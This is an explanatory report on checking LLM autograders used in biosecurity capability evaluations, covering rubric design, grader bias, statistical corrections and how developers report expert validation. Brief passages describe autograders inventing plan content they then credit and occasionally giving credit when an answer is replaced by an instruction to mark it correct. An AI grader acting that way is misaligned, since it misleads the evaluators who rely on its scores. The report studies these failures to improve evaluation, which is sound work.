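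A laboratory trial would be better evidence than either grade. The AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 models first wrote protocols that were judged accurate, and that these protocols have since proved feasible in a wet lab. So some favourable judgements have held up in practice. But testing only the protocols that graders liked can't show which of the rejected ones would have worked.

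### Valid methods missing from the rubric

An autograder can also mark down a plan that would work if the plan uses a valid method missing from the rubric. For example, researchers can get DNA into chloroplasts by shooting DNA-coated particles at a leaf, or by removing the cell walls and treating the cells with a chemical. If the petunia rubric listed only the first method at level 3, a plan that used the second would score 2, even if the whole plan was correct.

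Like other kinds of overly strict grading, this error may be more dangerous in a safety test than leniency. It may also become more common as models improve, because a stronger model might draw on a recent paper or combine methods in a way the experts hadn't considered, whereas a weak model will probably suggest the best-known method, which the experts are likely to have listed.

AISI's expert check can't catch this error, because the experts only see plans that the autograder rated feasible. An evaluator would also have to show them some low-scoring plans, ideally starting with those that earned many partial credits. A plan that scores 2 out of 10 but earns 72% of the partial credits either lacks one essential component or includes it in a form that the grader didn't credit.

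Rubric writers could instead tell the grader to accept any method that would work. They would not need a complete list, but the grader would have to judge which methods work. An autograder that accepts generic vectors might also accept methods that sound plausible but fail.

### Invented content and unchecked facts

Autograders sometimes give credit for text that isn't there. Pencharz and colleagues found that, even after they tuned the prompts, their grader occasionally invented information that wasn't in the plan. For example, a petunia plan might never explain how to identify the altered cells, but the grader might still write that it does and move on to the next level. Such errors are more likely to raise a score than to lower it, because the grader checks for things the plan should include.

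Taking the median of ten runs removes errors caused by details the grader invents only occasionally. It doesn't remove them when something in the plan prompts the grader to invent a detail in nearly every run, such as a heading for a step that the text never describes. An evaluator could ask the grader to copy out the sentence that meets each requirement, then have a program check that the sentence appears in the plan. This would catch invented text, but not cases where the grader misunderstood a real sentence.

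AISI's autograder also can't check facts. If the experts kept the requirement for a named vector, a model could make up a convincing name, and a grader with no way to look it up might accept it. An expert would probably notice that the name was unfamiliar and search for it. A stricter rubric can therefore result in invented details, which are harder to detect than missing ones.

The same problem affects numbers. The grader can check the plan's temperature against the rubric if the rubric gives the correct value. If the rubric only requires the plan to state a temperature, the grader has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned the same wrong value as the model that wrote the plan.

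### Do newer models find planted errors?

AISI's check used 2024 models, and newer models know more biology. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether several newer models could find errors in short protocols. They took ordinary published protocols and used language models to introduce four kinds of mistakes: an unsuitable operation, the wrong material, a wrong value, or a step that relies on something the earlier steps haven't provided. The test set had 2,649 protocols of up to seven steps, and about half contained an error.

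Each model judged whether individual steps were correct and, separately, whether the whole protocol contained an error. The table shows how many of the real errors the models found and how often they flagged something correct. BioPRM is a smaller model that Shao and colleagues trained for this task on more than 22,000 similar protocols.

| Model | Faulty steps found | Sound steps flagged | Faulty protocols found | Sound protocols flagged |
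|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 9.4% |

GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 found about three-quarters of the faulty protocols but flagged nearly half of the sound ones. When they judged a particular step, they missed more than 40% of the errors. Because most steps were correct, a program that called every step correct would have been right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than either model.

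False alarms are a bigger problem in longer protocols. If GPT-6-luna flagged 8.4% of the steps in correct 30-step plans, it would raise an average of about 2.5 false alarms per plan. If these occurred independently, it would flag at least one step in 93% of the plans, and an autograder that failed every plan with a flagged step would reject nearly all of these correct plans. Even BioPRM would flag at least one step in about 39% of the plans.

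The results may understate what GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 can do. The prompt told them to reply with a single digit and no explanation, whereas AISI's autograder writes out its reasoning first. They were also the only GPT and Claude models in the comparison, so larger ones might do better. Some of the false alarms may also have been justified, because some of the "sound" protocols may contain real mistakes. Shao and colleagues had people with biological expertise review the protocols they collected themselves, but not the ones they took from an existing dataset.

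The comparison between models is also approximate, because they may not all have been scored on the same set of protocols. Shao and colleagues counted only valid replies from the commercial models, and the published rates imply that about 43% of the protocols GPT-6-luna judged were faulty, compared with 49% of the full test set.

BioPRM's better results show that a specialised model can learn to find such errors, but it was trained on errors produced in the same way as those in the test. It did worst on steps that relied on something missing or no longer available, finding only 49% of them. To notice such an error, a grader must track what each step produces and what later steps need, and a long protocol has many more of these connections.

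### Real errors in student protocols

Li and colleagues gave models the harder task of naming the kind of error in a protocol and then rewriting the protocol to fix it. The main test had 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error. Two other language models scored the repairs, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. A complete repair earned 100, a partial repair earned 50, and a repair that left the problem unsolved or created a serious new one earned 0.

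| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct type | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | Claude Opus 5: correct type | Claude Opus 5: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing essential step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 | 47.4% | 25.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 72.6% | 52.6 | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 48.4% | 55.3 | 54.4% | 56.2 |

Both models had trouble with vague instructions, the category closest to AISI's generic vectors, and identified the error type in fewer than half of these protocols. The low repair scores are less surprising, because once an exact volume has been replaced with "an appropriate amount", the text may give no way to recover the original number.

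The models were much better at detecting that a step was missing than at supplying it. This weakness matters less for grading, since an autograder only has to detect the omission. But it suggests that a model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what the protocol needs.

Models do better on multiple-choice tests. On 108 questions about problems in protocols, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 83% of the time and people 79%. Li and colleagues point out that the two tests measure different things, but a list of options gives a model a strong hint about where to look. An autograder reading a long answer gets no such hint unless the rubric provides one.

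Li and colleagues also tested models on mistakes people made by accident. They collected 259 protocols written by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Specialists found the main mistake in each, classified it and wrote a correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the correct type of error in 43.6% of these protocols, compared with 50.8% for the planted errors.

LabCompiler, a system built around the same model, checks a protocol, repairs it, and checks it again before turning it into instructions for people and laboratory robots. It identified 54.4% of the student errors, compared with 66.9% of the planted ones. When the researchers also gave it lessons drawn from 400 other planted errors, it reached 76.8% on the student protocols, almost the same as its 77.6% on planted errors. This suggests that practice on artificial mistakes can help a model find real ones. Its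 repair score on the student protocols was still only 55.5.

The student test may be easier than real grading because the specialists kept only protocols whose main defect they could clearly identify and correct, which excluded the most ambiguous cases. Every protocol in both sets contained an error, so neither test shows how often the models would have flagged a sound protocol. The *BioPRM* results suggest that they could do so often.

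The repair scores also come from autograders. To check them, Li and colleagues had two biologists independently score each response in a 30% sample, without knowing which model had written it or what score it had received. Across the four kinds of task checked this way, the experts' average scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the autograders'. But close averages can hide disagreement on individual answers, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the scores matched. The autograders also had a corrected protocol to compare each repair with, which a grader of an open-ended answer usually lacks.

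### Why grading a whole answer is different

A planted error usually sits in a protocol that is otherwise correct. If someone changes one temperature in a published method, the surrounding steps may still reveal what it should be. But when a model writes a protocol based on a mistaken idea, it may carry the mistake through every step. For example, a petunia plan based on the wrong kind of marker gene might recommend chemicals and microscope settings that are wrong but consistent with each other, so a grader looking for contradictions wouldn't find any.

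An autograder also has to decide how much an error matters. In Shao and colleagues' test, a protocol with any error counts as faulty, but on AISI's scale, one error might make a plan useless while another only lowers its chance of success. An autograder that finds every error but can't tell which ones make a plan useless will still give some plans the wrong score.

The instructions also differ. Shao and colleagues asked their models to look for mistakes, while a grader using a rubric usually looks for required content. A model that could find a wrong temperature when asked may overlook it while checking whether the plan includes an incubation step. But a good rubric specifies what to check and the correct value, which the models in these tests weren't given. An autograder could therefore do better than the *BioPRM* results suggest if its rubric is precise, or worse if it is vague.

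An evaluator could combine the two approaches by having a model search each plan for errors after the autograder has scored it. Automatically lowering scores based on that search would be unwise, given the false alarm rates in the table. The search would be more useful for choosing which plans experts read first.

### Could missed errors explain the novice study?

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of problems, including a long-form task. Some participants could use several language models as well as the internet, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

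Long-form virology was the only one of the eight tests on which the models didn't help. Participants without them averaged 0.582 and those with them 0.534, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The task had six parts and took up to 13 hours. With only about 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' lack of effect to everyone receiving the key scientific paper at the start, rather than to the grading. Participants then had to interpret the paper instead of finding the method themselves, which left less for a model to contribute. The scores fit this explanation, since participants without models scored 0.582 on this task but only 0.051 on another virology test and 0.104 on a test about human pathogens.

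The graders used a rubric, but the paper doesn't say whether they were people or models. Zhang and colleagues report that they accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions for the last part, so they scored them on only seven of its ten criteria. This makes it harder to compare the participants with models working alone, which had complete instructions and were scored on all ten. The omission affected both groups of participants, so it probably doesn't explain why they scored about the same.

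Missed feasibility errors could still have played a part. Participants without a model had the paper in front of them and could have named most of the correct steps. If the rubric mainly gave credit for mentioning those steps, an answer with a fatal mistake might have scored as well as one without. Across the whole study, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models increased the share of responses in which participants corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. If the models helped in this way on the virology task, scores from a rubric that overlooked such errors would not have shown the benefit.

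This is speculation, and the opposite is possible too. Participants with models wrote longer responses across the study, so a grader that favoured length would have raised their scores and might have hidden harm from using the models. Experts could test both ideas by regrading a sample of the answers for feasibility without knowing which group wrote them.

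## How can a few expert grades expose and correct a biased autograder?

A small set of expert grades can show whether an autograder errs in a consistent direction. It can also help an evaluator estimate how experts would have graded the answers they didn't read. The reliability of both results depends on how many answers the experts grade and how the evaluator picks them.

### Four biases to test for

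General leniency is the easiest bias to find, because the evaluator only has to compare the experts' average grade with the autograder's on the same answers. AISI's experts downgraded most of the petunia plans they checked, which is some evidence of leniency in biology. Deng and colleagues also found leniency in school science, where their grader often labelled irrelevant answers "partially correct".

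The evidence that graders prefer long or polished answers comes mostly from outside biology. Dubois and colleagues cite studies that used general chatbot questions, and note that length bias has often appeared when a model chooses between two answers. In biology, a longer petunia plan may deserve its higher score because the plan needs detail, so a link between length and score doesn't prove bias. The evaluator has to check whether length raises the autograder's scores more than the experts' scores.

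The evaluator can also test for bias without experts by adding a page of accurate but useless background to a petunia plan, or having a model rewrite the plan in smoother prose, and running the autograder again. A consistent change in the score is a sign of bias. Deng and colleagues tried similar changes on student answers. Paraphrasing made little difference, but adding irrelevant words lowered the grader's accuracy. Swapping words for synonyms lowered it most, partly because some swaps changed the meaning. The researchers also replaced whole answers with fixed text, such as the word "solution" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. The grader rejected over 90% of these, but it occasionally filled in the missing explanation from the reference answer and gave credit for it.

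In biology, the regrading of *BenchBench-Protocol* left it unclear whether graders favour their own model family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with almost no favouritism. A Mistral grader and a newer Gemma grader each marked an older Gemma model and a Qwen model on biology questions. The older Gemma model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the Qwen model, but the Mistral grader scored it 12.7 points lower and the Gemma grader scored it 11.5 points lower, a difference of only 1.2 points between the graders. These questions had known answers, so the result may not hold for protocols.

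Scores can also shift when the provider updates the grader model. In the closest example from biology, the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, changing from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 barely reduced the average error. Average error doesn't show direction, so the evaluator should also check whether the new grader is more lenient or more severe than the old one. Fiedler points out that this check needs no new expert grades, because the new grader can score answers that experts have already graded.

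### Estimating bias and capability together

If model B writes longer plans than model A and the autograder favours length, comparing their average scores confuses the bias with the difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues separate them with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. They introduce the factors gradually over a series of examples. For one autograder, one group of experts and two models, we can combine the main ones as follows:

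score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, *c*)

φ = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*M* + β₃*L* + β₄*GL*

Here φ is a hidden, continuous measure of how good an answer looks to a particular grader, and the other terms have these meanings:

- β₀ is the average of φ across graders and models, for an answer of average length.
- *G* is 1 if the autograder gave the score and −1 if an expert did. This makes β₁ half the gap between them, and a positive value means that the autograder is lenient.
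- *M* is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so β₂ is half the difference in capability between the models.
- *L* is the answer's length, in thousands of words above or below the average. β₃ is the average benefit of length across both kinds of grader, which may simply reflect better content.
- *GL* is *G* multiplied by *L*. β₄ measures length bias, since it is positive only if extra length helps more with the autograder than with the experts.
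- *c* is a list of cutpoints that divide φ into the possible scores. They don't have to be evenly spaced.

The probability that a plan scores at least 5 is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*c*₄ − φ)), where *c*₄ is the cutpoint between 4 and 5. Suppose the regression estimates β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.4, β₃ = 0.3, β₄ = 0.2 and *c*₄ = 0. The table shows the resulting chances that a plan passes.

| Plan | Experts | Autograder |
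|---|---|---|
| Model A, average length | 48% | 71% |
| Model B, average length | 29% | 52% |
| Model B, 1,000 words longer | 31% | 65% |

If model B's plans were usually 1,000 words longer than model A's, the autograder's raw pass rates would be 71% and 65%, making the models look almost equal, while the experts' rates would be 48% and 31%. The regression can recover the difference between the experts' rates because it estimates the effect of length separately for each kind of grader.

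Dubois and colleagues test for favouritism by adding a separate coefficient for each pairing of grader and model. They illustrate this with simulated scores from one expert and two autograders, each from the same family as one of the models. The results suggested that each autograder favoured its own family, but the estimates' ranges overlapped enough that a firm conclusion would need more data.

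The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each coefficient and narrows that range as data come in. The resulting range, called a credible interval, is useful when there are few expert grades because it stays wide, which shows that the coefficient is still uncertain. An evaluator can also have several experts grade different answers, and the regression will estimate each expert's severity partly from the other experts' grades.

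A bias can also be clear but too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a gap of less than about 0.18 in φ as negligible, which is a common convention. But a shift of 0.18 can raise a pass rate from 50% to more than 54%, which could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. In a safety test, the evaluator should choose the cutoff for a negligible gap based on the decision the test will inform.

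Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data in their examples, so the examples show how the method works but not how biased any real autograder is. The method also needs answers that both the experts and the autograder have graded, ideally of varied length and from every model under comparison. If model B wrote all the long plans, the regression could not easily separate a preference for length from a preference for model B.

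### Correcting the pass rate

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know what share of a model's plans experts would pass. The evaluator can estimate this with a simple formula that uses the autograder's pass rate, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of expert-approved plans that the autograder passes, and specificity is the share of expert-rejected plans that it fails.

In the ten-plan example, the autograder passed all three plans that the experts passed, so its sensitivity was 1.0. It failed only four of the seven that they failed, so its specificity was 4/7, or 0.571. If θ is the share that experts would pass, the autograder's pass rate *p* is

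*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a pass rate of 60%, this is (0.60 + 0.571 − 1) / (1.0 + 0.571 − 1), or 30%. To check this, we can suppose that 30 of 100 plans are feasible. The autograder passes all 30 and three-sevenths of the other 70, which is another 30, for a total of 60.

This correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, dates from 1978, when it was used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is most useful for answers that the experts haven't graded. If the same autograder passes 80% of a new model's plans, the corrected share is 65%, and if it passes 50%, the corrected share is 12.5%.

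The denominator measures how well the autograder separates good plans from bad ones. If it is zero, the autograder passes both at the same rate and its scores can't be corrected, so the derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case. A small denominator also shrinks the measured differences between models. With the error rates above, an increase from 10% to 30% feasible plans would appear as an increase from 49% to 60%. A lenient autograder can therefore overstate every model's ability while understating how fast models are improving.

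Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an autograder that passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones can be too generous to weak models and too harsh on strong ones. In their example, the autograder passes 90% of correct answers (sensitivity 0.9) and fails 70% of wrong ones (specificity 0.7). It would pass 36% of answers from a model whose true score is 10%, but only 84% from a model whose true score is 90%. The bias changes direction at a true score of 75%. An evaluator who tested this autograder only on an old, weak model would conclude that it was lenient, and might then wrongly assume that a strong model's true score was lower than the reported one.

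*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied the correction to real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether paired items from different reviews were similar. On a set with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Even this fairly accurate grader needs correcting when similar pairs are rare. If it called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%.

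### How much can a small validation set show?

If AISI's experts downgraded four of five plans, the exact binomial 95% interval for the downgrade rate runs from 28% to more than 99%, which is wider than the approximate interval given earlier. Five checks can show that the autograder has a problem, but not how large the problem is. If the experts checked 50 plans and downgraded 40, the interval would be 66% to 90%.

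The correction formula's result is even less certain, because the formula divides by an estimate. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. For the ten plans above, it runs from 0% to 100%, even if the autograder grades an unlimited number of further plans. The corrected share of 30% is correct for those ten plans, but they provide almost no evidence about any others.

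Now suppose the experts grade 100 randomly chosen plans and pass 30. The autograder has the same error rates as before and passes 60% of several thousand plans from the same model. The table compares three ways to estimate the share that experts would pass.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 30% | 15% to 45% |
| The 100 expert grades alone | 30% | 21% to 39% |
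| Expert grades adjusted with the autograder's | 30% | 22% to 38% |

The evaluator would get a better estimate from the expert grades alone than from the formula. The formula uses those grades only to estimate error rates, so it ignores the fact that experts passed 30 of 100 random plans.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula gives a more precise estimate than spending the same expert time on direct grading. If the autograder's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the true pass rate must also be between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven autograders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

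The last row of the table uses PPI++, a method that starts with the expert grades and uses the autograder's to refine them:

estimate = expert pass rate + λ × (autograder's pass rate on all plans − its pass rate on the expert-graded plans)

If the autograder passed 64% of the expert-graded plans but only 60% of all plans, the experts probably saw a slightly better sample than usual, so the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls by half the four-point difference, from 30% to 28%. PPI++ sets λ according to how informative the autograder is. If the autograder is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the experts' average. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods he compared, but in this example it narrows the interval only slightly. Much of the gain in precision would have to come from a better autograder or more expert grades.

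Lee and colleagues estimate that, in one favourable case, the correction formula needs about 200 expert grades to give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The corrected share in that case is zero, so they cut off the half of the interval that falls below zero. With the petunia error rates and a true share of 30%, the formula would need about 800 expert grades.

### Can an evaluator reuse the correction for a new model?

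Experts have limited time to grade a new model's plans before its release. Lee and colleagues argue that the formula can correct the new model's scores using expert grades of an older model's plans, even if the new model is much better, provided that the autograder's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ can't do this, because it needs expert grades of answers from the model under test.

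Fiedler tested whether the error rates stay the same, using Gemma's and Qwen's answers to biology questions. Both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With the Mistral grader, the formula's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The raw scores had also understated Gemma's performance relative to Qwen's, and the shared correction made that error much larger.

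Separate corrections for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma about 15 points ahead, which overstated its lead. In mathematics, the error rates looked similar for both models, but the shared correction still found a clear difference between them even though they were almost equal. Similar error rates therefore make a shared correction more plausible but don't prove it is safe.

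These were short questions, but there are reasons to expect the same problem with long protocols. Suppose a stronger model uses valid methods that are missing from the petunia rubric, and the autograder's sensitivity falls from 1.0 to 0.7. If the autograder passes 60% of the model's plans, the old correction estimates that experts would pass 30%, when they would actually pass about 63%. A seemingly rigorous correction would lead the evaluator to report less than half of the model's true pass rate.

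Experts should therefore grade at least some answers from each new model. An older validation set is still useful for comparing graders, because changing the grader doesn't change the answers.

### Which answers should experts grade?

In the check that Pencharz and colleagues describe, experts review only the plans that the autograder passed. This makes sense if the main worry is a false alarm, but it leaves the true share of feasible plans uncertain. Suppose the autograder passes 60 of 100 plans and experts confirm that 30 of those 60 are feasible. The true share is 30% if none of the 40 failed plans is feasible, and 50% if half of them are. Checking only the passes therefore gives a lower limit on the model's capability, but the evaluator needs an upper limit to rule a capability out.

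A random sample provides both and is the simplest basis for estimating overall bias, but it may include few of the most informative plans. If the autograder passes only 5% of plans, a random sample of 40 would contain about two passed plans.

An evaluator can avoid this by sampling the autograder's passes and failures separately and weighting each group's results by its share of all plans. Suppose experts read 30 plans from each group, confirm 15 of the passes, and upgrade 3 of the failures to passes. If the autograder passed 60% of all plans, the estimated share that experts would pass is 0.6 × 15/30 + 0.4 × 3/30, or 34%. If the evaluator instead treated the 60 plans as a random sample when calculating sensitivity and specificity, the correction formula would give 51%.

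Lee and colleagues propose another way to divide the experts' time. A pilot with about ten good and ten bad answers roughly shows which error is more common, and the experts then grade more answers of the kind that adds most to the uncertainty. This narrows the interval, but someone must know which answers are good before the experts grade them. The evaluator would have to guess from the autograder's scores or use answers written to a known standard.

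Checking plans that scored 4, 5 or 6 shows how often small errors change the verdict and whether the feasibility threshold is in the right place. It can miss large errors, because a plan that deserves an 8 but gets a 2 when the grader misreads one requirement falls outside that range.

Experts can also read the plans on which repeated runs of the autograder disagree. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each student answer and withheld the grade when too few runs agreed. For right-or-wrong grading, requiring more runs to agree reduced the share of answers graded automatically from 98.2% to 85.6% and raised accuracy on them from 77.4% to 81.1%. By these figures, the grader was right on only about half of the additional answers withheld, so disagreement identified difficult cases.

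But nearly three-quarters of the grader's errors remained among the answers on which the runs agreed. Checking disagreements is a good way to find vague criteria but a poor way to find consistent bias, because an autograder that accepts a generic vector on every run produces no disagreement to check.

If experts have time to grade 50 answers, about 30 should probably be a random sample and the rest suspicious cases, such as low-scoring plans with many partial credits. The evaluator should use only the random sample to estimate the overall pass rate, and use the other grades to improve the rubric. After changing the rubric or the prompt, the evaluator needs new expert-graded answers, because the old ones are no longer an independent test.

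### Which direction of error matters more?

When a developer wants to rule out a capability, an autograder that grades too severely is more dangerous than one that grades too leniently. The evaluator therefore needs to check the autograder's sensitivity, and can estimate it only if experts read some of the plans the autograder failed. High specificity does not show that sensitivity is adequate, since an autograder that failed every plan would have a specificity of 1.0.

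A lenient autograder can raise a false alarm, which may lead the developer to delay a release or add restrictions that stop legitimate researchers from using the model. The developer can usually discover the mistake by having experts read the plans that caused the alarm. A severe autograder's mistakes may go unnoticed, because nobody has the same reason to reread the plans it failed.

Leniency also weakens a finding that a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 40% and a lenient autograder passes 60% of plans, correcting for the leniency might reduce the pass rate to 30%, which is below the threshold. However, a low score from an autograder known to be lenient is good evidence of safety, because experts would have scored the model even lower. Experts would have given a higher score than a severe autograder, so a high score from one is strong evidence of capability.

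The uncertainty should count against whichever claim the developer is making. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a capability because fewer than 40% of a model's plans are feasible. The corrected estimate of 30% isn't enough if its interval extends to 45%. The 100 random expert grades would barely be enough, since their interval ends at 39%. To claim that the model has the capability, the developer would need the lower end of the interval to be above 40%.

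### When should experts grade everything?

For a small test, having an expert grade every plan may save time and be more reliable. It removes the uncertainty about how an expert would grade the plans, though a second expert might still disagree.

Experts should also take over when the autograder can barely tell good answers from bad. In this situation, Fiedler advises against searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result, and suggests making a weaker claim. If experts can't read every answer, their grades on a random sample are better than unreliable grades on all of them.

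Full expert grading is most valuable when a single feasible plan would change the decision. Suppose experts read 50 of 900 plans, chosen at random, and find none feasible. Almost 6% of the 900, or about 50 plans, could still be feasible. Unless the autograder has shown very high sensitivity on that model's answers, experts would have to read the other 850 to be confident that none is feasible.

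## What do developers report about checking their autograders?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's expert grades, so they have to judge the autograder by what the developer publishes, usually in a system card. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to show developers what to include and help readers notice what is missing. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

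### STREAM's three autograder items

STREAM has 28 items, three of which concern autograders. No more than 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a developer reports on human graders or on an autograder. For each item, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a longer one.

| Item | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
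| Which model graded | The report names the base model | It also states whether the developer fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, and how |
| How it graded | The report describes the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged an answer | It also gives an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and states whether the grader scored each answer more than once and how the developer combined the scores |
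| Whether anyone checked it | The report states whether the developer compared the grader with experts, with another autograder or with nothing; if with experts, it gives their number and qualifications | It also gives an agreement statistic and states whether the comparison covered all or part of the test |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last item with an invented developer. Three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random tenth of the answers, 192 of 1,920, and their grades have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. The experts also report no egregious errors. A developer can report all of this in two sentences, but the grading takes much longer. The graders in STREAM's example of human grading spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that pace, the three experts would need about 77 hours in total if each graded all 192 answers,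 which would cost about $11,500 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

A developer can also earn the full point without checking its autograder, provided it admits this and briefly explains why. A developer that had three experts regrade 200 answers but published no statistic would earn only half a point. The rule fits STREAM's purpose, which is to rate how openly developers report their tests, whatever the tests' quality. But a full mark doesn't mean that anyone has compared the autograder with a biologist. A developer can also earn it by comparing the autograder with a second one, which may share the first one's biases.

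Even a report with full marks on STREAM could leave out facts that a reader needs before trusting a rule-out decision. McCaslin and colleagues don't require developers to state whether the autograder was more lenient or more severe than the experts, and a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with either. They also don't require developers to state whether the experts saw the autograder's grades before giving their own. An expert who has just read a model's confident explanation for a 6 may be less likely to give a 3. STREAM does require a statement about blinding when people do the grading, so this second omission may be an oversight.

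### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reporting. All three reports came out before STREAM, so none of the companies could have been following it.

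Two analysts rated most of the tests separately, then all three authors met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote when necessary. They sent the results to each company's safety team and invited objections before finalising the ratings. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could rate some items differently.

Reed and colleagues found that the companies had met 16 of 23 items at least partly, including eight fully, when each item was scored by the best mark any test received. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, and its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

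These counts cover everything from the threat a test addresses to how the company interpreted the result, so 8 of 22 is not a score for the autograder. Reed and colleagues publish the rating for each item in a spreadsheet alongside the paper. The paper itself focuses on other gaps: sample questions, the prompts and tools used to get the best performance from a model, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

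Some of these gaps also make it hard to tell whether a test needed an autograder. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell from this description whether the questions had clear right answers or called for open-ended planning. A program could score the first kind, but the second would need an expert or an autograder.

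One of their examples shows how much a scoring detail can change a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test from SecureBio when asked to pick a single correct option. When SecureBio asked them to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had at least stated which format it used, so a careful reader could see that a harder version might separate the models. An undisclosed change of autograder could hide or create a gap of the same size without readers being able to tell.

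### OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes long-form biorisk questions that cover five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific. The grader was a version of o1-preview from before OpenAI applied its safety measures, which presumably made it less likely to refuse to read the answers. OpenAI validated the grader's agreement with "a trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the autograder based on the expert's comments.

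This account deserves some credit under STREAM's requirements. OpenAI names the grader and specifies the version. It mentions "iterating" on the autograder but doesn't describe the changes, so it probably falls short of the full point for the first item. It mentions that the model used detailed rubrics, but gives no grading instructions or example prompt and doesn't state whether the model graded each answer more than once. It reports that one expert did the check and describes that person's expertise very briefly, but gives no agreement statistic and doesn't state how many answers the expert read.

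OpenAI used a single expert, so it couldn't have measured how much experts disagree with one another on these answers. It is also unclear whether the expert graded answers independently or reviewed the autograder's grades for mistakes. OpenAI changed the rubric and the grader afterwards, so the agreement it first found may not hold for the version it went on to use. Measuring agreement for that version would have required new expert grades, and OpenAI doesn't report any in the card.

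The model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published four months later, described the same grader and the same kind of expert check. Keeping one grader makes scores easier to compare between models. But the grader, o1-preview, was by then older than the models it graded, and the results of a check on earlier models' answers might not apply to later ones.

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that "helpful-only" versions of both models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, scored above 20% in every category. The card doesn't explain the choice of 20%, which could be a rough estimate of how experts would score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI study, includes an expert baseline for what appears to be the same test, which it calls Gryphon Free Response. In that study, gpt-oss scored higher than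 the experts after the researchers trained it to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology.

An expert baseline helps with a biased grader, provided the same grader scores the experts' answers. If the grader adds five points to every score, the gap between the model and the experts stays the same. The baseline doesn't help if the grader favours the way language models write, because then only the model gets the extra points.

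OpenAI also concluded that the test was reaching saturation, meaning that it could no longer distinguish well between strong models. The models may have become that good, but a lenient autograder would also make a test appear saturated too early. One expert's unquantified agreement is little help in deciding between these explanations.

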